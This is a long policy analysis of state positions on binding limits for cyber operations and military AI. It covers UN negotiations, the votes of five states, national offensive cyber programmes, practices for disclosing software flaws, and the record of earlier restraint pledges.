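Russia also reduced the number of outsiders who might notice a breach. Member states blocked 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to attend the plenary, and Russia alone objected to 43. Its delegate said these groups engaged in "unfounded political attribution" of computer attacks or in propaganda, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening meeting. Russia also complained that other states had blocked Russian organisations.

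A treaty has supporters beyond Russia's closest partners. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela want binding rules, and China called the Russian concept a very good basis for discussion. Brazil, which also wants the laws of war to apply in full, saw no contradiction between existing law and a later treaty for cyberspace. The Russian association NAIIS hopes that new obligations would help stop the spread of malicious software and hardware, which would be another limit on transfers.

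Russia could probably start negotiations on a security treaty if it chose to. The Global Mechanism works by consensus, but the General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by a simple majority, which is how the cybercrime talks began. A Russian-led resolution on the future of the cyber talks won 112 votes in 2022, though a rival French and Egyptian one won 157. Yet Pavlova and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, Russia had not introduced a resolution to start negotiating a security treaty. It may be waiting until it has the votes. It may also find the proposal more useful than a negotiation, in which other states would rewrite the text.

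### China's position papers

China submitted its own paper to the Global Mechanism in July 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) states that the taboo on cyber warfare has been openly broken and that AI is lowering the threshold for attacks. China wants states to prevent a cyber arms race and to write rules that keep up with the technology.

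The paper's firmest statement is that no country should sabotage another's critical infrastructure. Its examples include energy, transport, water, finance and, less predictably, the defence industry. Unlike the 2015 norm, the statement has no qualification about international law. But "sabotage" does not obviously cover an intruder who gains access to a power grid and waits. Western governments accuse Chinese hackers of this kind of pre-positioning, and Beijing denies it.

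Much of the rest calls for independence from foreign technology, with each country free to choose its own AI systems and suppliers without having to take sides. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents this "digital sovereignty" as a new principle that succeeds the "cyber sovereignty" China has long promoted. Cyber sovereignty mainly supported a government's control over its own part of the internet, and digital sovereignty adds a claimed right to buy and sell technology without American interference.

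China's 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security came closer to restricting espionage than the 2026 paper, which has no clause on spying. The initiative calls on states to oppose mass surveillance of other states and the theft of important data from their critical infrastructure. It is voluntary and has no means of verification, but it shows that Chinese diplomats can write a clause about spying when they want to.

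### The dispute over peaceful use

China and Russia say that cyberspace should be for peaceful use. China concludes from this that the UN should be very cautious about referring to the laws of war (international humanitarian law). In a 2019 submission to the first UN working group, China argued that states should never recognise cyber war as lawful.

The usual reply is that these laws restrain war without endorsing it. Brazil's delegate said in July 2026 that if rules for war legitimised fighting, the Geneva Conventions would have done so long ago. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, added that omitting the law would only leave civilians less protected. The reply seems right on the narrow question of whether a rule of war endorses war.

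Cuba raised a stronger version of the worry, that if a cyberattack can count as an armed attack, the victim may claim a right of self-defence and respond with conventional weapons. A country that expects to be accused, perhaps on evidence it never sees, has reason to fear that. But this objection concerns the rules on when a state may use force, and a government could maintain it while accepting the protections for hospitals and civilians.

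At the same July meeting, China also gave two practical reasons for caution. It said that soldiers and civilians are hard to tell apart in cyberspace, and that large technology companies from "certain countries" have become deeply involved in wars. The second point is fair, because American companies have helped Ukraine defend its networks and stay online, and lawyers disagree about when such help makes a company a lawful target. But both points raise questions about how to apply the law, which is what Switzerland's group wanted to discuss.

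Earlier in the same statement, the Chinese delegate asked major countries to use cyber technologies "with caution" during armed conflicts, which concedes that armies will use them. China cannot easily ask for restraint in wartime while avoiding the law that defines it.

China's objections have had some effect. At the last session of the previous working group in July 2025, many delegations complained that the draft no longer referred to humanitarian law but still included proposals for new conventions, according to Digital Watch. The final report does not explicitly mention humanitarian law.

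China says little about its own offensive cyber activity. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Thematic Debate*, told the UN's disarmament committee that cyberspace had become a battlefield and that a "certain country" was using cybersecurity to suppress others. The United Kingdom doesn't describe its secret operations at the UN either, but in July 2026 it claimed a right to use cyber capabilities within the law. China's July statement and position paper make no equivalent claim, although few doubt that China has cyber forces.

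China has also opposed wording that could have made it answerable. Pavlova and colleagues report that the working group removed a paragraph on states' responsibility for proxies on their territory at China's demand, and that China rejected obligations arising from the general law of state responsibility. China's demand to remove the paragraph is better evidence of motive than the speeches are, because the paragraph would have applied to every country and required no new treaty.

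### AI governance

China's AI proposals are broader than its cyber papers and even less restrictive. China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2026 Xi Jinping put forward four more proposals, including one to keep AI secure and controllable, according to *Facing the questions of the AI era*, a release from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A government action plan issued that month covers data, computing power, open-source software and training, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

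The most concrete result is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Russia, China and 27 other countries signed an agreement to set up in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its stated aims are to widen cooperation on AI and access to it, and to promote safe and ethical systems, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), a report from the Russian state agency Sputnik. Russia's government approved the agreement in November. China is therefore willing to create a formal international body for AI, which Washington opposes. None of the organisation's stated aims would restrict a member's cyber or military use of AI.

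Russia's AI diplomacy also favours access to technology. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the General Assembly's economic committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI development over Western opposition, and that the resolution's principles on the open exchange of technology were especially contentious. Open exchange would help countries that cannot freely buy American chips, including Russia and China.

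One passage in China's July cyber paper calls for global standards and a global system to test the risks of large AI models. Such tests might one day show what a model can do in a cyberattack, which is information a limit on capability would need. The paper proposes no such limit, and it adds that AI must not become a tool for "unilateral pursuit of hegemony".

In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) support the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons. But Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and thinks China and the United States should weigh the benefits of using it there. He is writing as a scholar and does not speak for the Chinese government.

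### Two readings of the drafts

Many Western analysts think the drafts are meant to restrain a stronger United States. Pavlova and colleagues suggest that a ban on particular cyber weapons would let Russia catch up if the West obeyed it and Moscow cheated. This explanation works well for 1998 to 2011, when Russia was behind and its texts mentioned information weapons, but less well for the 2023 concept, which would do little to shrink the American arsenal. The concept would instead weaken American responses, because Washington relies on public accusations and sanctions to punish intruders it cannot arrest.

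The other reading is that the stated fear is sincere. A government in Moscow or Beijing would have grounds for concern even if it had no plans to attack anyone. An organisation in Los Angeles runs the internet's central naming system, American companies supply much of the world's software and cloud computing, and Western governments and firms make most of the public accusations of hacking. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed how much American intelligence gained from this position. Russia had already refused to join the Budapest Convention, chiefly over an article on access to data stored abroad, which it believed would let foreign agencies enter its networks.

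This second reading explains the clauses that have lasted. Those on sovereignty and technological dominance appear in both the 2015 code and the 2023 concept, while references to information weapons were added and later dropped. The two readings are compatible, since a state that fears a stronger rival has good reason to want rules that restrict the rival's tools but not its own. In its 2023 foreign policy doctrine, Russia reserves the right to answer hostile acts, including those carried out through networks, with "symmetrical and asymmetrical measures". PIR Center reports that Russian experts regard information technology as part of the state's offensive and defensive potential.

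The cybercrime negotiations suggest that Russia also wants to control what people may say. The cybercrime convention is the only binding treaty in this field that Russia has got the UN to negotiate. Russia's 2021 draft listed 23 offences, and it wanted the convention to cover extremism and subversion. Fear of American power does not explain why a crime treaty should cover domestic dissent. The final text is mostly about ordinary crimes such as hacking and fraud, and Russia plans to ratify it with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*. Talks on an additional protocol begin in Vienna in January 2027, РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026) reported, and Russia has already proposed more offences.

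### How the five states voted

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so states can support them with little consequence, which makes a vote against one informative. The cyber resolutions of 2024 and 2025 passed without a vote, which means only that no state objected strongly enough to ask for one. The five states split over the AI resolutions in ways that could not be predicted from their positions on a cyber treaty.

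Russia, which wants binding rules for cyberspace, opposed even non-binding resolutions on military AI. It also voted with the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, noted that all the nuclear-armed states either opposed that resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine states that opposed it, so it abstained.

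In these votes, the governments declined to support a demand from the General Assembly about how they run their nuclear forces, but that doesn't mean they want machines to launch missiles. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents endorsed the principle in 2024.

The United States changed its position on military AI between 2024 and 2025, after a change of president. In 2025 it objected to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against a UN scientific panel on AI, AP (2026) reported.

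In the table, "not against" covers a vote in favour, an abstention or an absence, and a dash means that no individual vote is listed.

| Resolution | United States | United Kingdom | Israel | Russia | China | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN cyber working group, 2024 (no vote) | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Israel explained its position separately |
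| Global Mechanism, 2025 (no vote) | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Russia wanted a forum that could discuss binding rules; the United States refused any mandate to create them |
| Military AI, 2024 (159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining) | Not against | Not against | Not against | Against | Not against | Russia prefers the existing Geneva talks on autonomous weapons |
| Military AI, 2025 | Against | – | – | Against | – | The United States feared a step towards global governance of AI |
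| AI in nuclear command, 2025 (118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining) | Against | Against | Against | Against | Abstained | RSIS links the nuclear states' votes to concerns about regulating their use of nuclear weapons |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2026 | Against | Not against | Not against | Not against | Not against | The United States objected strongly to the panel |

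## What the five states spend, build and do

Budgets and past operations are a better guide than UN votes to what the five states would lose under a binding limit. The loss would depend heavily on whether the limit covered spying, pre-positioning or only disruption.

### How much American intelligence relies on electronic collection

The best public figures on reliance are American. They concern Section 702, a provision of surveillance law that lets the government compel American communications companies to help it collect the messages of foreigners abroad. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Value of U.S. Person Queries* (2026), in 2025 information from Section 702 appeared in 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's secret daily summary, and in 24 per cent of all reports by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

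The 63 per cent figure may overstate Section 702's importance, because an article counts if it contains any Section 702 information, even if its conclusion would have been the same without it. The agencies also released the figures while Congress was deciding whether to renew the law. A watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, repeated the number in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump’s Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026). This is hardly independent confirmation, because by then the board had only one member left, a Republican. President Trump had pushed for its three Democrats to resign the year before, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

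*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the law expired in June 2026, though existing court orders let the NSA go on collecting until 17 March 2027. Its critics want a warrant requirement to protect Americans who communicate with people abroad. American politicians are therefore at least willing to debate legal limits on a source that the agencies call "indispensable". But American courts would enforce those limits to protect Americans, whereas a treaty would mostly protect foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections.

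Under Section 702, the United States collects communications through companies on its soil, which much of the world uses for email and messaging. A ban on intrusion wouldn't affect this collection, because it doesn't involve hacking. Russia has no comparable companies, and China's have far fewer customers in the West, so both probably depend more on breaking in. A ban on cyber espionage might therefore deprive them of a larger share of their intelligence than it would the United States. No government publishes the share of its intelligence that comes from intrusions, so this can't be checked directly.

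The closest substitute is a secret US intelligence budget that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked to the *Washington Post* in 2013. Of the $52.6 billion budget, $4.3 billion went to cyber operations, including defence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Budget*. The documents recorded 231 offensive operations in 2011 and described GENIE, a $652 million project to plant hidden software in foreign computers, routers and firewalls, according to The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013). GENIE controlled just over 21,200 of these implants in 2008, and its planners expected at least 85,000 by the end of 2013, SecurityWeek reported.

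A few hundred offensive operations a year, compared with tens of thousands of implants, suggests that the agencies mostly used their access to gather intelligence or held it for later use. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one operation can use many implants. On those figures, a limit on entry would have affected nearly all of the American effort, and a limit on disruption alone only a small part.

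### Keeping or disclosing a flaw

A government that finds a zero-day can keep it secret and use it to break into systems, or it can tell the product's maker, which protects everyone who uses the product, including the government's own offices. American agencies choose between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the newsletter Zero Day, describes the process in some detail.

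An agency that finds a flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends keeping it secret or disclosing it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work. They include the CIA and Cyber Command, which want flaws to exploit, and the Department of Homeland Security, which has networks to protect. If they can't agree, the review board votes. If the board votes to disclose the flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to do so. The board reviews each withheld flaw again every year, or at once if the government learns that somebody else is exploiting it.

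The rules published in 2017 favour disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. They have large gaps, because they exempt flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement and flaws that a foreign government shares under a memorandum. Practice fell short of earlier rules from 2010 to 2013, when only the NSA reviewed the flaws it held, and it did so internally. The process is mostly policy rather than law, so a president can change it without asking Congress.

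The only official count of software flaws that the US government has disclosed to their makers covers the 2023 fiscal year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws that the review board had considered in earlier years and, according to Zero Day, had first voted to keep secret. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 the makers later fixed.

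The number of flaws withheld is secret. Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 per cent of those they reviewed. At that rate, the board would have kept about three new flaws in 2023, when it disclosed 29 new ones. But it also released ten that it had previously withheld, which suggests that the stock of withheld flaws had built up over a long time or that the true disclosure rate was lower. Exempt flaws would add to the total, and nobody outside government knows how many there are.

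Britain has a similar process. When GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, first published it, the agency acknowledged that it does not disclose every vulnerability it finds (GCHQ 2018). Two panels review each case before it goes to the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. The test is whether keeping a flaw secret has a clear and overriding benefit to national security, according to *The Equities Process* by IPCO, the watchdog for British surveillance powers. IPCO has had a statutory duty to oversee these decisions since December 2022. The United States has no outside overseer of this kind.

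A software flaw kept secret can remain usable for years. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study of one set of privately sold flaws, which generally survived for seven years or more, though AI tools that find flaws quickly may shorten that. The NSA used EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers, for five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it. Microsoft had issued a fix by the time the group published EternalBlue, but many computer owners had not installed it. WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks in 2017, then used EternalBlue to spread around the world.

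Uren (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy… Great, Amazing, The Best Yet*, thinks states are right to build such tools even though some will leak, because the state can use them for years and a thief for a much shorter time. Uren should compare damage rather than time. The 2017 attacks cost up to billions of dollars, and most of the victims had not benefited from the NSA's five years of use. Uren's newer example is also awkward for the argument. A manager at Trenchant, part of the American contractor L3Harris, began selling hacking tools to a Russian broker in 2022. A kit that Trenchant had developed for breaking into iPhones later turned up on Ukrainian websites and fake Chinese gambling sites.

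Governments know about these leaks and still keep their stocks of flaws, which is fairly good evidence that they value the flaws. A limit on possession would require them to give up everything they hold.

### The United States

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, March 2026) does not offer restraint in return for restraint by others. It promises to use offensive operations to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems." It credits U.S. government hackers with supporting the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and with leaving Venezuela's defenders "blind and uncomprehending" during the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

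Analysts disagree about how new the emphasis on pre-emptive disruption is. RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* calls it a major departure. Uren thinks the language is far more aggressive but the policy resembles a Biden-era commitment to "disrupt and dismantle" attackers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) also finds that each part of the strategy mirrors earlier policy. The case for continuity looks stronger, because American forces have worked this way since 2018.

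That year Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, adopted a doctrine called persistent engagement. Its main theorists, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for cyberspace. A nuclear deterrent works if nobody uses the weapon, but rivals in cyberspace are in constant contact and gain through a stream of intrusions that are each too small to justify a war. Threats of retaliation don't stop these intrusions. Under the doctrine, American operators therefore work continuously in foreign networks, where they can study an attacker's tools and disrupt some attacks before they start. The Pentagon calls this defending forward. During the 2018 midterm elections Cyber Command cut off the internet connection of a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, as Trump later confirmed.

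Persistent engagement gives the United States more to lose from a binding limit. A ban on entering foreign networks would stop work that Cyber Command does every day and regards as defence, whereas a missile treaty takes away weapons that a state hopes never to fire. The approach has also outlasted changes of president. At a 2025 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, a senator still described it as what the force should be maturing to do.

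For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked for almost $20.5 billion for cyberspace activities, up from about $15.1 billion, according to MeriTalk. Most of that would go to protecting the military's own systems. "Cyberspace operations" would get $7.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for Cyber Command. That category also covers defensive missions, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* shows that the Pentagon divides it by organisation, so nobody can work out the offensive share from the public budget.

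Even the full $7.7 billion is about half a per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence request, so spending is a poor measure of what the United States would lose under binding limits. Offensive cyber operations are cheap compared with ships and aircraft, which is part of their appeal.

The fastest growth is in AI. Cyber Command asked for $138 million for AI in cyber operations, an increase of 2,660 per cent, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The percentage is large because the previous figure was only about $5 million. The new figure is still about 3 per cent of the command's request. In the Pentagon's testimony to a House committee, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026), Sutton argued that those who adopt AI first will gain an advantage over "fast followers". This reasoning matters more for a treaty than the sum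 does, because an official who believes it will see any pause as a loss.

Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Its commander, General Joshua Rudd, did not break the number down, and it can't be compared with the 231 operations of 2011. The command also supported the American war against Iran in 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). Sutton called the Venezuelan raid, in which no Americans died, the best example of combining cyber operations with other force. Commanders who believe that hacking saves their soldiers' lives will resist giving it up, whether or not they are right. The public can't check, because the government has released very little about what the hackers did.

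The administration has also brought in companies. The March strategy promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, which companies could not legally act against at the time, according to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*. In August the White House authorised cyber firms to strike foreign targets, Tucker (2026) reported in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*. A limit would now have to cover these firms too, since a government could use contractors to get around its promise. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had said a forthcoming Pentagon strategy would emphasise offensive operations and AI.

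### The United Kingdom

The National Cyber Force, announced in 2020, runs Britain's offensive cyber operations. It combines staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the defence science laboratory. In April 2023 it published *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, an unusually open account of its approach.

According to that document, the force operates daily. It works against terrorists, criminals and hostile states, protects military deployments, counters disinformation and helps take down images of child sexual abuse. Its central idea is the "doctrine of cognitive effect", which means changing what opponents believe and how well they can function, and opponents may never learn that anyone interfered. For example, the force might make a terrorist group's messages go missing so that members begin to distrust their equipment or one another.

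A ban on attacks against power grids or hospitals would barely restrict the force if this account is complete, while a ban on all manipulation of other people's data would end most of its work. Any treaty requiring states to report their operations would also hinder the force, because a campaign to sow doubt stops working once the target knows who is behind it.

However, the account names no individual operation. Britain has acknowledged one campaign, against Islamic State's communications and propaganda, which GCHQ's director described in general terms in 2018. Terrorists are the least controversial target a government could disclose. Whatever the force does in Russian or Chinese networks is secret, and those are the networks where a treaty between states would matter.

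### Israel

Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit of the Israeli military, is roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA. It recruits many of its operators as teenage conscripts, and its veterans have founded much of the country's cybersecurity industry. Israel says little about the unit's work, but in 2018 the military credited the unit's intelligence with helping to stop an Islamic State plot against an airliner leaving Australia.

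Its best-known suspected operation is Stuxnet, malicious code that researchers discovered in 2010. Stuxnet got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB stick, since the plant had no internet connection. It used several zero-days to spread, then showed the operators normal readings while it changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke. It may have destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it together. Neither government has admitted this, though few experts doubt it.

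Later attacks on Iran follow a similar pattern, except that a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow has claimed several of them. The group poses as independent hackers, but news organisations and many analysts link it to Israel.

| Action against Iran | Reported effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Broke centrifuges at Natanz | Attributed to Israel and the United States |
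| Shahid Rajaee port, 2020 | Snarled shipping for days | Attributed to Israel by officials speaking to the press |
| Petrol stations, 2021 and 2023 | Stopped fuel sales across the country | Claimed by Predatory Sparrow in 2023; linked to Israel |
| Steelworks, 2022 | Started a fire at a plant | Claimed by Predatory Sparrow; linked to Israel |
| Bank Sepah and the Nobitex cryptocurrency exchange, 2025 | Disrupted banking and destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency | Claimed by Predatory Sparrow; linked to Israel |
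| Iranian cyber warfare headquarters, March 2026 | Struck the compound from the air | Admitted by the Israeli military |

Uren reports the only admitted action in the table, an air strike. He suspects that bombing hackers deters them far more than even the best cyber operation could.

Stuxnet was appealing because it might delay Iran's nuclear programme without a war. By 2025 Israel was bombing the programme openly, which weakens the idea that Israel relies on cyber sabotage to avoid fighting. Losing the intelligence it gets from hacking would probably hurt Israel more than losing sabotage, since air strikes depend on knowing where people and equipment are. A limit on attacks against civilian services would still rule out most of the operations in the table, if Israel was behind them. By staying silent, Israel keeps the option of such attacks without having to defend it under any rule.

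### China

China's record is mostly large-scale espionage. In 2015 the American government discovered that hackers had taken personnel records on about 22 million people from its Office of Personnel Management, a theft that officials linked to China. The files included background checks on people with security clearances, which would help any intelligence service identify spies or recruit new ones. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said one had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it, and that American intelligence would have done the same if it could.

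Salt Typhoon, a group that Western governments tie to China, later broke into American telephone companies. It collected call records, listened to some calls and reached systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Another group, Volt Typhoon, worries American officials because it entered the networks of power, water, transport and communications companies, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with major American bases. The United States and its allies jointly warned in 2024 that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

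Officials infer pre-positioning from the choice of target. A small water company holds few secrets worth stealing, but shutting it down during a war over Taiwan could slow an American response. Sutton described both Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon as part of a strategic shift from spying to preparing for conflict. That description fits Volt Typhoon well, but most of what Salt Typhoon is known to have done looks like ordinary espionage. As a Pentagon official asking Congress for money, Sutton had reason to group the two together.

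Beijing has called the Volt Typhoon accusations an American fabrication. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, made indirect remarks that the American delegation took as an admission and as a warning about Taiwan. The account comes only from the American side. If the delegation understood the remarks correctly, China was using the intrusions as a deterrent, which a rule against pre-positioning would take away.

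China also has a legal advantage in collecting software flaws. Since September 2021, companies that learn of a vulnerability in their products have had to report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rules also restrict researchers from publishing details before a fix exists or sharing them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division, whose engineer had found a severe flaw in the widely used program Log4j and told its American maintainers first.

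Early reporting of software flaws lets officials warn Chinese users. But a 2023 Atlantic Council report found that the ministry shares its database with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. That agency can therefore see some flaws before a fix is out. The American process covers flaws that the government finds or acquires, while the Chinese rule also covers those that private companies find. China could easily sign a treaty limit on stockpiling flaws, but compliance would be hard to check because the same database also serves defence.

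### Russia

Russia has used disruptive attacks against another country's civilians more openly than any of the other four. In December 2015 hackers opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Western governments blame both attacks on Sandworm, a unit of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, but Russia denies responsibility.

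They also blame Sandworm for NotPetya, which began in June 2017 with a malicious update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently, and it spread far beyond Ukraine to companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Russian firms were among the victims, so the attackers either lost control of it or didn't much care where it spread.

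On the morning of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, including some that Ukrainian forces relied on. It also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines. In December 2023 hackers wiped much of the network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and left about 24 million customers without service. Two years later, attackers damaged control equipment at about thirty wind and solar sites in Poland, a NATO member, but the power stayed on. Investigators pointed to Russia but disagreed about which of its services was responsible.

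These attacks have had less military effect than many people expected. Sutton says better Ukrainian defences, with help from the United States and private companies, blunted some of the most destructive ones. Russia also fires missiles at Ukrainian power stations, which does far more lasting damage than opening a circuit breaker. Russia would therefore give up rather little in wartime Ukraine by promising not to hack the grid.

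Russia would give up more by making the promise elsewhere. A missile strike on Poland or Germany would mean war with NATO, but cyber sabotage has not led to one so far. Even under its own treaty concept, Russia could deny such an attack and call any accusation baseless.

### Breaking in to defend

Some intrusions protect people. In 2014 Dutch intelligence hacked the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian espionage group, and a security camera near its office. According to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, the Dutch watched the group break into the US State Department and warned the Americans, who were able to fight the intruders as they worked. A ban on cyber espionage would have forbidden the Dutch operation as well as the Russian one.

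Access to an adversary's networks doesn't guarantee warning of an attack. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years when North Korean hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014. That access helped the US government attribute the attack to North Korea afterwards but did not prevent it.

Other defensive work does not require breaking into a network. According to Nextgov, Cyber Command's "hunt forward" teams look for intruders on the networks of allied countries that have agreed to host them. A ban on unauthorised entry would not affect these missions. But the teams find only intruders that have already reached the ally's network, while a spy in the attacker's own network may see the attacker choose its next target.

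Without inspectors, a state would have to spy on a rival's hacking units to verify that the rival was keeping a promise not to attack. A treaty that banned espionage along with attack would outlaw the most promising way to check compliance. Governments that wanted a limit to work would probably have to leave espionage out of the ban, but an intruder could then claim to be only checking compliance.

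### What secrecy hides

The United States looks unusually active in the public record, partly because so many of its secrets have leaked. Russia, Britain and Israel have had no disclosures comparable to Snowden's files, the Shadow Brokers' theft and a 2017 leak of CIA hacking tools. China had a smaller leak in 2024, when internal documents were published from i-Soon, a contractor that hacked foreign governments for Chinese agencies. The documents showed private hackers working in a competitive market and complaining about low pay, which outsiders could not have learned from the intrusions alone.

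Commercial research distorts the record in the other direction. Most of the large security companies that investigate intrusions are Western and have Western customers, so they write mainly about Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers. Chinese authorities now publish their own accusations, including one in October 2025 that the NSA had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time. They usually release less technical evidence than Western companies do, but the NSA probably does try to break into Chinese systems.

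Disruption is also easier to notice than spying. A blackout makes the news within minutes, but competent spying may go undetected, so the known cases tend to understate espionage.

Governments then choose which of their successes to reveal. The Trump administration advertises its hackers' part in military victories, perhaps to frighten adversaries and impress Congress. Britain describes the kinds of work it does but no specific operation against another state. Because officials have as much reason to exaggerate as to conceal, their boasts and denials are both poor guides to how useful an operation was.

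A state may still accept limits on a capability in which it has invested heavily. The United States spent more than two decades building biological weapons before President Nixon renounced them in 1969, without waiting for a treaty. But his advisers thought germ weapons were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and American forces had never used them in war. American officials, by contrast, describe their hackers as reliable and necessary, and send them into foreign networks every day.

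## How earlier promises of restraint were kept

Governments that refuse an unverifiable limit usually imply that they would keep it and their rivals would not. Four earlier promises offer a rough test of that fear. Three concern cyber operations and were not legally binding. The fourth is the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

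When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2015, the United States was threatening sanctions against Chinese companies. Chinese hackers had spent years copying designs and business plans from American firms, and Barack Obama told Xi it had to stop. On 25 September, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

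The pledge covered only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* points out that stealing intellectual property for any other purpose stayed permitted. Both governments wanted this because each wanted to keep taking such material itself. A spy could still copy the plans of a fighter aircraft to defend against it. The theft from the Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in June 2015, also fell outside the pledge. *Arms Control in Cyberspace?* (Litwak and King, 2015) classes it as traditional espionage. The word "knowingly" also excused a government whose hackers acted, or seemed to act, without its knowledge.

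The United States gave up very little. American officials had long maintained that their agencies don't steal secrets to help American companies, so only China was promising to change, but The Cipher Brief observes that China never admitted to any earlier spying.

The arrangements for checking compliance were weak. Ministers would meet twice a year, each side would answer the other's requests for information about malicious activity, and a hotline would handle disputes that escalated. There were no inspectors or penalties. In practice the evidence came from private security firms, which investigate break-ins for paying customers. Another article in Lawfare argues that these firms can encourage compliance, because a government that keeps its word gets credit in their reports.

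The most detailed count is in *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, an American security firm, which reviewed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. The table lists FireEye's figures alongside later statements from a competitor, CrowdStrike. The monthly counts and the 2017 entry come from Axios' *China broke hacking pact before new tariff fight* (2018), and the 2018 entry from Insurance Journal's *China Abandons Pledge, Returns to Very Active Hacking of U.S., Report Says* (2019).

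| Period | Chinese activity, as the security firms reported it |
|---|---|
| Before the US indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 | About 60 intrusions a month |
| After the indictments | Under 40 a month |
| After the threat of sanctions in 2015 | Under 10 a month |
| September 2015 to June 2016 | 13 groups broke into companies in the US, Europe and Japan |
| 2017 | Theft of intellectual property expanding again |
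| 2018 | "Back in full force" |

The monthly figures add up to far more than 262, so they must count a long break-in once for every month it lasted. They also come from a single firm, which saw mainly its own customers' networks.

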